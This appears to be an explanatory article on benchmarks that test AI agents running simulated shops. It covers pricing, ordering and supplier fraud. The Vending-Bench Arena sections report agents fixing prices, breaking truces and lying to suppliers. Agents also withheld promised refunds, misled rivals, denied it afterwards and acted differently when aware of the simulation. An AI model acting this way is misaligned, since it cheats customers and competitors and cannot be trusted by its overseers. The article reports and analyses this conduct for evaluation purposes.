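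Agents also tended to choose suppliers by price. Across all the models' runs, they picked the cheapest supplier 55.6% of the time and the one with the best quality 21.5% of the time, close to the 20% expected from choosing at random among the five suppliers for each product. Customers returned about 8,800 of the units that GPT-5.5 sold, compared with about 5,400 for the oracle, which sold almost twice as many units. Choosing the cheapest supplier isn't always a mistake, though, because a low price can make up for some returns. The share of best-quality choices doesn't take that into account.

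The models also often set the wrong selling prices. GPT-5.5 came closest, but its prices were still 17.9% away, on average, from an estimate of the most profitable price, compared with 2.0% for the oracle. In the earlier cola example, where the best price was about $2.63, an 18% error in either direction would cut the daily profit from $6.08 to about $5, while a 2% error would cut it by about one cent.

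Before 97% of its orders and price changes, GPT-5.5 had looked up every kind of information that Zhang and colleagues considered necessary. It did much of this by writing short programs, which raised its tool calls from 17 to 107 a day. It still priced badly, so lack of information doesn't explain all of the poor results. Grok-4.3 never gathered all the necessary information before acting, and its shop closed first. These measures show which errors accompanied poor results, but not how much money each error cost.

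The older models in the first version made cruder mistakes. Kimi K2 Thinking ordered 18,000 units of a single product, enough to fill 45% of that version's storeroom, and separately raised a price from 0.25 to 999. One agent searched the sales records using the wrong dates because it assumed that the simulation had begun on 1 January 2023, when the simulated year was 1991. Zhang and colleagues counted more than 300 implausible prices and orders. The simulation rejected zero and negative prices but accepted extreme ones.

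### Tests of ordering alone

When a simulated supermarket runs out of soup, the agent may have calculated badly, or it may have failed to adapt to changing sales. A newsvendor experiment makes it easier to tell these apart, because the researchers choose the distribution of demand and know the best order. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) compared three models with people in high-margin and low-margin versions of the problem. These are the average orders when every level of demand within a range was equally likely:

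| | High margin (best order 225) | Low margin (best order 75) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People | 177 | 134 |

People ordered too little when margins were high and too much when margins were low, but they still ordered more at high margins than at low ones. GPT-4 hardly responded to the margin, and LLaMA-8B ordered more when margins were lower.

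The low-margin errors cost more than the high-margin ones. The two best orders are consistent with demand of anywhere from 0 to 300. If that is the range, GPT-4's high-margin order gives up less than 4% of the best possible profit. In the low-margin version, any order above 150 loses money on average, and all three models ordered more than that. The average human order would still have earned about 38% of the best possible profit.

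When demand followed a bell curve and margins were high, GPT-4 ordered 181 units on average, close to the best order of 184. But it also ordered 176 in the low-margin version, where the best order was 117. It seems to have ordered about 180 whatever the problem, which was nearly right in one of the four cases, so it would have earned almost full marks on a benchmark with only that case.

Average orders don't show how an agent reacts to feedback. *AIM-Bench* (2025) has agents place orders for 20 rounds and considers two numbers that might mislead them, the average demand and the most recent demand. If demand in each round is independent of the last, the previous round's sales don't help predict the next round's demand. An agent whose orders rise and fall with the previous round's sales is therefore adapting badly, while one that orders the same wrong amount from the first round has probably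 calculated badly. GPT-4's four similar averages look more like a calculation error.

RetailBench is harder because past sales there help the agent estimate demand but don't fully reveal it. If a shop stocks 20 cans and sells all 20, the agent knows that demand was at least 20 but not whether it was 21 or 60. An agent that keeps ordering too little therefore keeps underestimating demand. The three models in the newsvendor experiment are also much older than those in RetailBench. In addition, once an agent that can write code knew the demand distribution, it could calculate the best order exactly.

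### Stockouts and waste behind the same profit

Two shops can make the same profit and treat their customers very differently. In the bread example, an order of 25 loaves earns exactly as much on average as an order of 15:

| Loaves ordered | Expected profit | Days on which bread runs out | Share of demand served | Loaves thrown away per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $18.75 | 50% | 75% | 3.75 |
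| 20 | $20.00 | 33% | 89% | 6.67 |
| 25 | $18.75 | 17% | 97% | 10.42 |

A *service level* measures how reliably a shop meets demand, either as the share of days without a stockout or as the share of demand it serves. Even the most profitable bread order leaves the shelf empty on one day in three. An owner might prefer to order 25 loaves to keep customers coming back, or 15 to limit waste. If a benchmark reports only profit, the owner cannot tell which of these aims an agent would favor.

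RetailBench reports waste and stockouts separately, but either figure can be misleading on its own. MiniMax-M2.5 let a smaller share of its goods expire than the oracle did, but its shop still failed on day 73. GLM-5.1 had a stockout on only 23% of its days, compared with 68% for the oracle, but it sold only about four different products a day, so it had few that could run out.

The stockout figure counts any day when at least one product runs short. Suppose each of 40 products independently runs out on 3% of days. The chance that at least one is missing on a given day is then 1 − 0.97^40, or about 70%, so about 127 days out of 180 would count as stockout days. The oracle's 122 stockout days could therefore occur even if the shelves were almost always full. The share of demand served would be a better measure, and a simulation can calculate it exactly because it generates the demand. A real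 supermarket can only estimate it, because most customers who find an empty shelf leave no record of what they wanted.

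## EconEvals and Vending-Bench Arena: setting prices against rivals

The supermarket in RetailBench has no competitors, so its best prices depend only on customers and costs. When a shop has rivals, its best prices also depend on what they charge, and they may respond to any change it makes. EconEvals and Vending-Bench Arena both test how agents set prices against rivals. EconEvals uses short, abstract economic problems. Vending-Bench Arena puts several vending machines at one location, and the agents managing them can email each other.

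### Trial and error in EconEvals

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) contains three business tasks in which the agent has to discover the rules of the market by experiment. Each task lasts 100 periods. The agent takes one action per period and sees the result. Every period begins a new chat session, so the agent keeps notes and can look up its earlier attempts.

In the procurement task, the agent has a budget and a list of bundles, such as two units of product A and three of product B for $2. It proposes a purchase plan and learns how good the plan was, but never sees the formula behind the rating. In the scheduling task, it assigns workers to jobs without seeing the workers' preferences among the jobs or each job's ranking of the workers. After each attempt, the environment reports one or more problems with the assignment, and the agent tries to find an assignment without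 any.

The agent has no rivals in the pricing task. It sets prices for several products and sees how much it sold and earned. Demand changes in a regular pattern, so the agent may have to learn, for example, to raise its prices a little every period. An agent can get a full score in procurement by finding the best plan once, but in pricing it must keep choosing good prices after an initial period of exploration.

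Fish and colleagues tested three models on 12 versions of each task at three difficulty levels. The table shows the models' average scores, out of 100, at the lowest and highest levels.

| Model | Procurement, basic | Procurement, hard | Scheduling, basic | Scheduling, hard | Pricing, basic | Pricing, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.8 | 54.6 | 100 | 36.3 | 83.2 | 58.7 |
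| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3 | 35.5 | 63.5 | 16.1 | 68.8 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4o | 43.8 | 9.0 | 37.4 | 3.2 | 76.1 | 46.7 |

A negative score in scheduling means that the assignment was worse than a random one, so GPT-4o did barely better than chance on the hard version. A chatbot that answers 70% of difficult questions correctly may be useful, but an agent that scores 70 in procurement buys plans worth 30% less than the best available. Fish and colleagues suggest that in industries with thin margins, an agent might need to score above 90 or 95 to be worth using. None of the models they tried, including some released in April 2025, scored above 70 on a hard task. Those models are all old now, and current ones may do much better.

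Question-answering tests hardly distinguished the three models. On MMLU, a broad exam, GPT-4o scored 85.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 85.9%. On 1,000 questions from STEER, a test of economic reasoning, all three scored between 80% and 82%. But on the hard version of EconEvals' procurement task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored six times as high as GPT-4o, so EconEvals detects differences that the other tests miss. Those differences may not matter in a real purchasing department, because some of them may come from how well each model handles this particular set of tools and notes.

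### Tests with no right answer

Fish and colleagues designed *litmus tests* for business decisions that have no correct answer. These tests measure an agent's tendency, and a higher score is not better than a lower one. In one test, the agent assigns work for a company and has to balance revenue against equal pay. Giving every large job to the most productive worker raises revenue but widens the gap in pay.

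A score of 0 on this test means that the agent put equality first, and 1 means that it put revenue first. GPT-4o scored 0.07, close to the 0.02 it scored when its instructions mentioned only equality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.16, compared with 0.01 under those instructions, so it gave revenue some weight. The single-goal runs also test reliability, because if a model can't equalize pay when that is its only task, an unequal result may reflect a lack of skill rather than a preference. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse on this check, so its score of 0.33 is harder to interpret.

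A simpler test measures patience by offering the model either $100 now or a larger amount later. Fish and colleagues estimate a yearly interest rate from many such choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 11.9%, so it treated $100 today as worth about $112 in a year. The rate was 8.0% for Gemini and 7.0% for GPT-4o, the most patient of the three.

The last litmus test has two agents set prices against each other and measures whether they compete or collude. This would be hard to turn into an ordinary benchmark because high prices help the sellers and hurt their customers, so someone would have to decide whose interests count. Scoring each agent on how close its price is to the best response to the rival's current price would not work either, because an agent may earn more over many periods by passing up a quick gain.

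### Two sellers who cannot talk

The test follows earlier experiments by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Two agents based on GPT-4 sold competing products for 300 periods. In each period, an agent set its price without knowing its rival's, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents couldn't exchange messages. They were told to pursue long-run profit, and their instructions did not mention collusion.

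Customers in these experiments choose by a logit formula of the kind RetailBench uses. In the basic version, each product costs $1 to supply and has a utility of (2 − price) ÷ 0.25, while buying nothing has a utility of 0. The *competitive price* is the one at which neither seller could earn more by changing its own price alone. Economists call this a static Nash equilibrium, and here it is about $1.47. The *monopoly price*, about $1.92, is what a single owner of both products would charge. For every 100 customers, the formula gives these profits:

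| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

Two sellers who both charge the monopoly price earn about 50% more than two who both charge the competitive price. But either one can earn even more by cutting its price to $1.66, at least until the other responds. High prices therefore last only if both sellers expect a price cut now to lead to lower prices later.

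The GPT-4 agents settled on prices above the competitive level with both of two slightly different prompts. One included an instruction not to take actions that undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that a lower price than the competitor's will usually sell more. Prices were higher with the first. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer trace part of the effect to the agents' concern about starting a price war. The owner of the kettle shop could easily write either sentence without suspecting that it would change how her agent treats a rival.

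In EconEvals, Fish and colleagues measure collusion by how far prices exceed the competitive price. The simplest way to put such a measure on a scale from 0 to 1 is to divide by the distance to the monopoly price:

collusion score = (average price − competitive price) ÷ (monopoly price − competitive price)

In the market above, an average price of $1.70 would score about 0.5. After 21 runs per model, GPT-4o scored 0.71, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.46 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.42. GPT-4o's score would correspond to a price of about $1.79 and Claude's to about $1.66. The difference between GPT-4o and Claude was statistically significant. Gemini failed one of three reliability checks.

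A high score doesn't prove that the agents were cooperating. An agent that starts with a high price and rarely tries a lower one would look collusive even if it never considered its rival. The reliability checks reduce this risk, but an agent that prices well alone may still explore too little against a competitor. Customers pay the higher price in either case, so the score measures the harm to them better than it measures the agents' intentions.

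The more patient a model was, the higher its collusion score. That agrees with economic theory, because a patient seller cares more about the profits it would lose in a price war. But with only three models, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six, and Fish and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin. The interest rates are also too similar to explain much of the difference in collusion if a period is a day. Even at 11.9% a year, a seller would discount tomorrow's profit by only about 0.03%.

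### Vending machines on the same street

Andon Labs created Vending-Bench Arena by putting several agents into Vending-Bench 2 together, each managing its own machine at the same location. The agents may cooperate and trade, but each has its own score. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news digest, they can also send each other money, and they know their rivals are AI agents but see only human pseudonyms. Unlike GPT-4 in the earlier experiments, these agents can explicitly agree on prices. In the United States, the Sherman Act generally makes such agreements between real companies illegal.

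Customers in the Arena "almost always pick the cheapest options", according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so a one-cent difference can move a whole day's sales. Suppose two agents run machines selling the same bottled water, which costs them $1.50 a bottle. Customers buy 40 bottles a day from the cheaper machine, or 20 from each if the prices are equal. The agents have agreed to charge at least $2.15.

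| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2.15 | $13.00 | $13.00 |
| A cuts its price to $2.14 | $25.60 | $0 |
| B matches the price | $12.80 | $12.80 |

A gains $12.60 on the first day by breaking the agreement. If B only matches the new price, A then earns 20 cents a day less than under the agreement, so the gain would take 63 days to disappear. This makes a single one-cent cut very tempting. But if the cut starts a price war that brings both machines down to $1.75, each earns $5.00 a day, and A's gain is gone within two days. An agent that expects a price war therefore has a good reason to keep its promise, at least until the last days of the year, when there is little time left for retaliation.

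This example exaggerates the temptation a real shop would face. People often buy from the nearest machine and don't compare prices to the cent. In the logit market described above, B still earned $20 for every 100 customers after A undercut it by 26 cents, whereas here it earns nothing after a cut of one cent. How often agents form and break agreements in the Arena may depend heavily on how the designers programmed the simulated customers.

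### Claude Opus 4.6 and its successors

Andon Labs published its first detailed account of misconduct on 5 February 2026, after testing Claude Opus 4.6. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary on a fan site, describes how the agent recruited all three of its rivals, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

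Opus 4.6 also made money at its rivals' expense. When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and kept its own good suppliers secret. Several simulated months later, according to Futurism, it denied misdirecting anyone.

Opus 4.6 also misled suppliers and customers. It told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, though it had also been ordering from others. The supplier cut its price by 40%. When a customer named Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar, Opus 4.6 promised her a $3.50 refund but decided not to send it. In its review of the year, it listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies and estimated that this had saved hundreds of dollars.

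Andon Labs found no deception of this kind in Claude Opus 4.8, which it tested in May. Opus 4.8 still joined price agreements, though less often than its predecessors. In one case, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after agreeing to coordinate. It often threatened a price war against agents that charged less than the agreed price. It also priced badly without any agreement, charging much more for a Coke than its competitors and refusing to lower the price when sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning". It lost to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

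Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only agent to propose price agreements in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both. It also planned to make one rival dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate that rival's prices.

Five runs are too few to reliably estimate how often a model colludes, so Andon Labs also used other business simulations it had built for its own research. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose an agreement. But the share of its emails that were about coordination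 was also more than twice as large, so the number of emails doesn't fully explain the difference in cartel formation.

### The July 2026 runs

The best-known Arena results come from six runs that Andon Labs held in July 2026 between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechCrunch reported the results on 29 July, and many other outlets followed.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that no machine should sell water for less than $2.15. According to a commentary on the Bulgarian site Pogled.info, which gives the fullest account, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 agreed, but Sol then lowered its own price to $2.14 and took all the business for a day. Opus 5 sold nothing, so it matched the price the next day. Sol then complained to management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined and disqualified for breaking the rules of competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude,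 break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), a trade-press report, confirms that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six runs, according to Pogled.info. It also offered rivals wholesale discounts if they kept their retail prices above a certain level, and threatened a price war when they refused. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. These counts would be more informative alongside the number of truces each agent joined, since an agent that joins more has more to break. Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed dividing up the products or setting minimum prices.

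The three agents also treated customers differently. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over the six runs, while Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. Cheating customers doesn't reduce later sales in the simulation. Sol still won, with a final balance of about $7,400, compared with $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed. If the $655 covers all six runs, Sol's refunds came to about $109 a run, or only 1.5% of its final balance.

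TechRepublic and Vending Times both wrongly report $11,182 as Opus 5's balance in the competition. On the Andon Labs leaderboard, this is its average in the single-player Vending-Bench 2. Balances are lower in the Arena, as we would expect if three machines share the same customers and undercut each other.

TechFeed also notes that days before these reports, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be true, because a model may rarely deceive people in its developer's tests but do so more often over a simulated year of bargaining with rivals. That is a reason to include long simulations in tests of conduct, though it is unclear which result is closer to how the model would behave in a real company.

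### Profit as the only goal

An obvious objection is that the agents did what their instructions asked, but accounts of those instructions differ. Claude World reports a single sentence telling the agent to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance", and the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay gives nearly the same wording. According to TechRepublic, the aim in July was to make more money than the other models.

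The prompt that Andon Labs publishes for Vending-Bench 2 is much longer and words the goal differently. It tells the agent that its primary goal is "to maximize profits and your bank account balance" over a year, and that it will be "judged solely" on the final balance. Andon Labs may have changed the wording between runs, or the Arena may have its own version. The difference matters because an agent could read "whatever it takes" as permission to lie, while a rule about scoring gives no such permission. In the experiments with GPT-4, much smaller changes in wording could shift prices.

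But the prompt can't explain all of the agents' behavior. Sol had the same opportunity as Opus 5 to ignore refund requests, but paid far more of them. GPT-5.5 turned down every price agreement that Fable 5 proposed. If these agents had equivalent instructions, the differences must come largely from the models.

TechRepublic argues that the setup also resembles real deployments, where companies may give agents hard financial targets and little supervision. Agents in the Arena could report problems to management, but every report received the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody intervened. An agent may learn from a year of identical replies that reporting problems is pointless. A real owner could be just as inattentive, but customers could sue her and competition authorities could fine her.

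A second objection, which also applies to Vending-Bench 2, is that the agents knew it was a game and might treat real customers better. Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time", and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Claude World reports that Andon Labs was not particularly concerned about Opus 4.6, given the simulated setting, but saw a question for the future as developers increasingly train models to achieve goals and not just to be helpful assistants.

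Awareness of the simulation doesn't affect behavior consistently, though. In one case Andon Labs quotes, Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed agents to coordinate prices. In another, it declined to collude because doing so was probably against the rules. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused on the grounds that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. If a model behaves well only to avoid a penalty, its conduct in a real shop will depend on whether it expects to be caught.

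Fable 5's behavior is especially hard to explain. In one run, it called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, which it would have had no reason to do if it thought nothing in a simulation mattered. Andon Labs speculates that the model is more likely to avoid misconduct that is easy to detect than misconduct that does serious harm. Alternatively, its training may have covered fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing.

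Explicit rules might change these results. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests AI agents that manage other AI agents. In that test, a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour of every model. A similar experiment in the Arena would compare runs under the usual prompt with runs whose prompt also forbids price agreements and false claims. If the misconduct disappeared, the original results would mostly show how agents behave when an owner leaves out the rules. Misconduct that continued despite the rules could not be explained as agents only following instructions.

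## E-Commerce Bench and Business Arena: running an online shop from supplier to customer

Agents in Vending-Bench could win discounts by lying, because a language model played the suppliers. E-Commerce Bench, released in August 2026, uses fixed bargaining rules for its suppliers instead. It also gives the agent much more to manage, including several online stores, shipping, returns and suppliers who cheat. Business Arena, the simulated wholesale shop, appeared the same month. Its designers built tools for finding out why an agent made or lost money. Teams at the Chinese company Alibaba created both benchmarks.

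### A year on a simulated shopping site

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 (Chinese yuan) and one year on a simulated shopping site. The agent can run up to four stores at once and chooses from twelve types, such as fashion or pet supplies. A store costs ¥500 to open and ¥60 to ¥130 a day to run. The agent bargains with suppliers, sets prices, ships orders and handles returns. Its final score is the money in its accounts at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count.

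The 6,886 products come from Taobao and Tmall, Alibaba's own shopping sites. Fan and colleagues set the hidden figures, such as how strongly price affects demand, after studying the sites' records. They gave the big sales festivals invented names so that a model couldn't recognise one and set prices from memory.

The simulated working day lasts 600 minutes, and every tool except the one that ends the day uses some of it. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes and opening a store takes 60. An agent that checks its bank account, warehouse and one store every morning spends 30 minutes a day on these checks, or more than 18 working days over the year. A message takes 30 minutes whether it goes to one supplier or to ten, so an agent saves time by asking several for prices at once.

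The harness limits each model to 128,000 tokens of history. When the history reaches 120,000 tokens, it deletes the oldest steps until it has freed about 60,000. The agent is told this rule in advance and can save up to 20 notes, which the harness never deletes. Most agents made little use of the notes, which accounted for only 2.1% of all tool calls, and Qwen3.5-Plus never wrote one.

The agent pays suppliers immediately, but the site holds the revenue from each sale for nine days after shipping. The money then goes to a platform account, and the agent has to transfer it to the bank. In one example, 40 units of an accessory cost ¥2,447 on the first day and brought in no cash until day 16. If the bank balance stays below zero for ten days in a row, the run ends in bankruptcy, even if the shop is profitable.

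Ten of the 90 runs ended this way. Two GPT-5.5 runs failed on day 17, before they received any revenue. Across all runs, agents had overdrawn bank accounts on 177 days, and on 66 of those days they could have covered the shortfall by withdrawing money already in the platform account.

Demand follows a formula like the one in Vending-Bench, with two additions. Late shipping and frequent returns hurt a store's reputation, which reduces its sales. The formula also limits how much each store and product category can sell. On one promotion Saturday, these limits cut the expected sales of an accessory from 128 units to 9. If an agent fills a store with similar products, they therefore mostly take sales from each other.

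Agents rarely adjusted their prices to any of this. Half of the 18 models changed prices fewer than three times a year on average.

### Suppliers with fixed bargaining rules

Each supplier in E-Commerce Bench has two parts. A program called the *negotiation kernel* accepts the agent's offer, refuses it or proposes a new price. A language model then writes the reply, choosing only the wording because it must state the kernel's price. If the model misquotes the price, the agent still can't buy at the wrong figure, because the program checks every acceptance against the kernel's latest quote.

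Suppose the agent wants a health product with a market price of ¥199.75. In one pairing from the runs, a supplier called Ridge Express quoted ¥149.81. Its *floor*, the lowest price it would accept, was ¥101.27, but the agent couldn't see this. When the kernel turns down an offer, it usually lowers its own price by a share of the remaining gap:

new quote = last quote − share × (last quote − floor)

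The share depends on the type of supplier, and it is smaller when the agent has been raising its offers quickly. For the most common type of honest supplier, it is about 30% if the agent holds firm, so the quote would fall from ¥149.81 to about ¥135 and then to ¥125. The toughest type concedes at most 16% of the gap, and for this product it stops conceding once the agent's offers rise by an average of about ¥14 a round.

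The quotes and the kernel's decisions to accept offers are partly random, but the program fixes the random numbers in advance for each supplier, product and round of business. Two agents that make the same offers therefore get the same answers, which makes runs comparable. If one agent pays ¥110 and another ¥125, they must have bargained differently. If a language model played the supplier, one of them might simply have received a more generous reply.

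Fixed rules remove most of the randomness from the market, but the models still behave differently from run to run, so five runs per model is a small sample. GPT-5.5 averaged ¥702,000 across its five runs, with a standard deviation of ¥616,000, and went bankrupt in two of them. The wording of suppliers' replies and their advertised delivery times can also vary between runs.

The bargaining rules in E-Commerce Bench also don't account for order size or the agent's arguments. A real wholesaler might well give a discount for large, regular orders, but an agent here can't lower the price by promising them, whether or not the promise is honest.

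About a quarter of the suppliers, 152 of 576, are fraudulent. Some overcharge, accepting no less than a minimum price that can be up to 1.5 times an honest supplier's, and press the agent with membership fees, promises of later discounts or invented deadlines. Others bargain over normal prices but deliver only 60% to 70% of the goods, or send defective ones that customers return at least 40% of the time. The agent can't detect fraud from the opening quote, so it has to notice a suspicious sales pitch, unusually slow concessions or a problem with the delivery.

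Fan and colleagues disclose that the supplier data also contain an accidental clue to which suppliers are honest. Each supplier's email address ends in a number, and within every product category the honest suppliers have the lower numbers. An agent that spotted this pattern could avoid fraud without sending any messages. None of the 18 models seems to have spotted it, since all approached fraudulent suppliers about as often as chance would predict. But the code is public, so later models could learn the pattern in training.

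### Six measures beside the money

Fan and colleagues report six process measures alongside the final score. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most money, ¥1,431,425 on average, but it wasn't the best on any of the six.

| Measure | What it records | Best result | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation quality | How far the agent brings an honest supplier down from the market price (0) to the floor (1) | 0.81 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 0.67 |
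| Fraud avoidance | Share of purchasing money paid to fraudulent suppliers | 0.12% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 18.48% |
| Cash flow and solvency | Largest fall in total assets, as a share of their peak | 13% (GLM 5.2, high setting) | 28% |
| Operational efficiency | Profit per tool call | ¥479 (Claude Fable 5) | ¥363 |
| Operations execution | Percentage points that the agent's own pricing adds to the return rate | −0.05 (Qwen3.7-Max) | 4.46 |
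| Learning | Overpayment on repeat orders, compared with the same prices in random order (1) | 0.83 (Qwen3.8-Max-Preview) | 1.22 |

An agent that always accepts the first quote scores about 0.50 on negotiation, so the 18 models' scores of 0.60 to 0.81 are less impressive than they look.

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 16th of 18 models on fraud avoidance. It placed an order with 31.7% of the fraudulent suppliers it approached, compared with 4.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The exact rank is uncertain because a few large orders can determine it. For 15 of the models, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the average share.

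Sol earned the most even though nearly a fifth of its purchasing money went to fraudulent suppliers, partly because cheating is fairly mild in this simulation. Suppliers that overcharge still ask prices that an honest supplier might, and those that deliver short still send most of the goods. The final balance alone would not show an owner this fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at bargaining and at avoiding fraud but ended with only ¥259,000. Most models also went back to suppliers that had cheated them. Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and product that the agent dealt with at least twice.

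The learning measure compares each repeat order with the lowest price the agent has already paid that supplier for that product, counting a new low as no overpayment. If an agent pays ¥100, then ¥110, then ¥120, it overpays by ¥10 and ¥20, or ¥15 on average. The average across every possible sequence of those three prices is ¥8.33, so the agent's ratio is 15 / 8.33, or 1.8. An agent that paid the same prices from highest to lowest would score 0.

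Across 8,647 repeat orders, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of bargaining prices down over the year. Fifteen scored clearly worse than a random sequence of prices would, which means their prices tended to rise. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored slightly better than random, and only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview scored clearly better.

Forgetting may be part of the explanation, since the harness deletes old prices and the agents took few notes, but it can't be all of it. In one session, GPT-5.6 Sol reminded Ridge Express that it had last paid ¥103.11, and the supplier's price still fell only to ¥116.74. Each reopened negotiation also begins with a newly drawn quote, which the records don't include, so Fan and colleagues can't check whether later sessions started from higher quotes. Paying somewhat more may even have been sensible, since the product still sold for about ¥200 and each further message would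 have taken another 30 minutes.

### A wholesale shop with tariffs and permits

Business Arena gives an agent $80,000 and 30 simulated days, which represent one calendar year. The agent buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses in several countries, in competition with 60 scripted sellers. Pan and colleagues took 965 supplier offers for 135 products from Alibaba.com listings and kept details such as prices, minimum orders and delivery times. The agent has more than 60 tools and can write its own programs. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote filters to select suppliers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program that set a separate price for each country.

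The agent has to judge demand from signals of varying quality. Festival dates are reliable, but Google Trends data lag behind the market and early reports of events may be false. Still, a program that used only public signals ranked the opportunities almost exactly as the hidden demand figures did, with a correlation of 0.97. Suppliers are harder to judge because some exaggerate their quality or delivery speed, and the agent finds out only after ordering.

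Each day, the shop pays $200 in overhead plus 0.5% of the value of its stock, so an agent holding $40,000 of goods pays $400 a day. Freight, tariffs and commissions reduce what it earns on each sale, and any stock left at the end counts for only 85% of its purchase price.

The permits that an agent needs before it enters a market are legal ones, so the test doesn't cover a company's internal approvals. The fine for selling without a permit grows with each violation:

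fine for violation number k = the larger of $500 and 15% of the order's value, multiplied by k or 5, whichever is smaller

Even for small orders, the first five fines are $500, $1,000, $1,500, $2,000 and $2,500. Each later fine is at least $2,500, so ten illegal sales cost at least $20,000, which is a quarter of the starting money.

In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro was explicitly warned that it was trading without a permit. Its reasoning included the need to fix the problem, but it never applied for a permit and incurred 34 violations and $80,000 in fines. It might still have scored full marks on a question-answering test of whether it recognised the rule.

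Average final net worth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 150 runs by 15 models, 51% lost money. Only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 kept their starting capital in all ten of their runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead is uncertain because its results varied widely and the confidence intervals of the top three models overlap. All the runs also used the same simulated market, and the ranking might be different in another.

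Fines account for much of the lowest-ranked models' losses. DeepSeek V4 Pro ended with an average of $40,804 after paying $39,650 in fines, so without them it would have roughly broken even. With fines added back, the six lowest-ranked models would each end with between $66,000 and $81,000. This is a rough estimate, since permits also cost money and a fined agent has less to reinvest. Still, these models' low scores seem to result more from missing permits than from poor trading.

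### Reference strategies

The first of Business Arena's three diagnostic tools is a set of reference strategies. Unlike the oracle in RetailBench, they use only information available to the agents, which makes them a fairer standard. The table compares some of them with models.

| Strategy or model | Final net worth | Products bought | Share of stock sold | Margin per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
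| Bayesian export compounder | $436,000 | 52 | 61% | 73% |
| Relationship-led wholesaler | $260,000 | 26 | 59% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,000 | 7 | 66% | 52% |
| Premium account house | $170,000 | 32 | 52% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $169,000 | 8 | 94% | 39% |
| Velocity market-maker | $127,000 | 48 | 48% | 58% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $21,000 | 6 | 39% | 12% |

The best strategy earned more than twice as much as the best model's average. It starts with small purchases of many products and estimates how profitable each one is in each country. As sales come in, it updates the estimates, spends more on the products that do well and drops the others. Towards the end, it stops expanding and turns its stock into cash. Like the other strategies, it checks for permits before every sale, and none of them paid a fine.

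The comparison suggests that the leading models made two mistakes. They bought only seven or eight products, so they had few chances to find a very profitable one, and they priced them too low. The best strategy left more stock unsold than GPT-5.6 Sol did but earned almost twice the margin.

It is less clear how much of the gap a newcomer to this market could close. The strategies can't read hidden data, but their designers knew how the simulation works and which signals matter. A model has to discover this within 30 days. Experienced traders who had never seen the simulation would be a fairer human baseline.

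### Tracing profit to single decisions

The second tool, *attribution*, links each gain or loss in the accounts to the action that caused it. Pan and colleagues record what the agent looked up, what it then did and how much money the resulting order made. This can separate good decisions from bad ones within a run. Gemini 3.5 Flash calculated the full cost of delivering one product to Brazil and earned a margin of 31.5%. For another product, it underestimated delivery costs and lost 37% on an order. The final balance combines the two results, so a developer improving the model can't tell from it which decision to reward.

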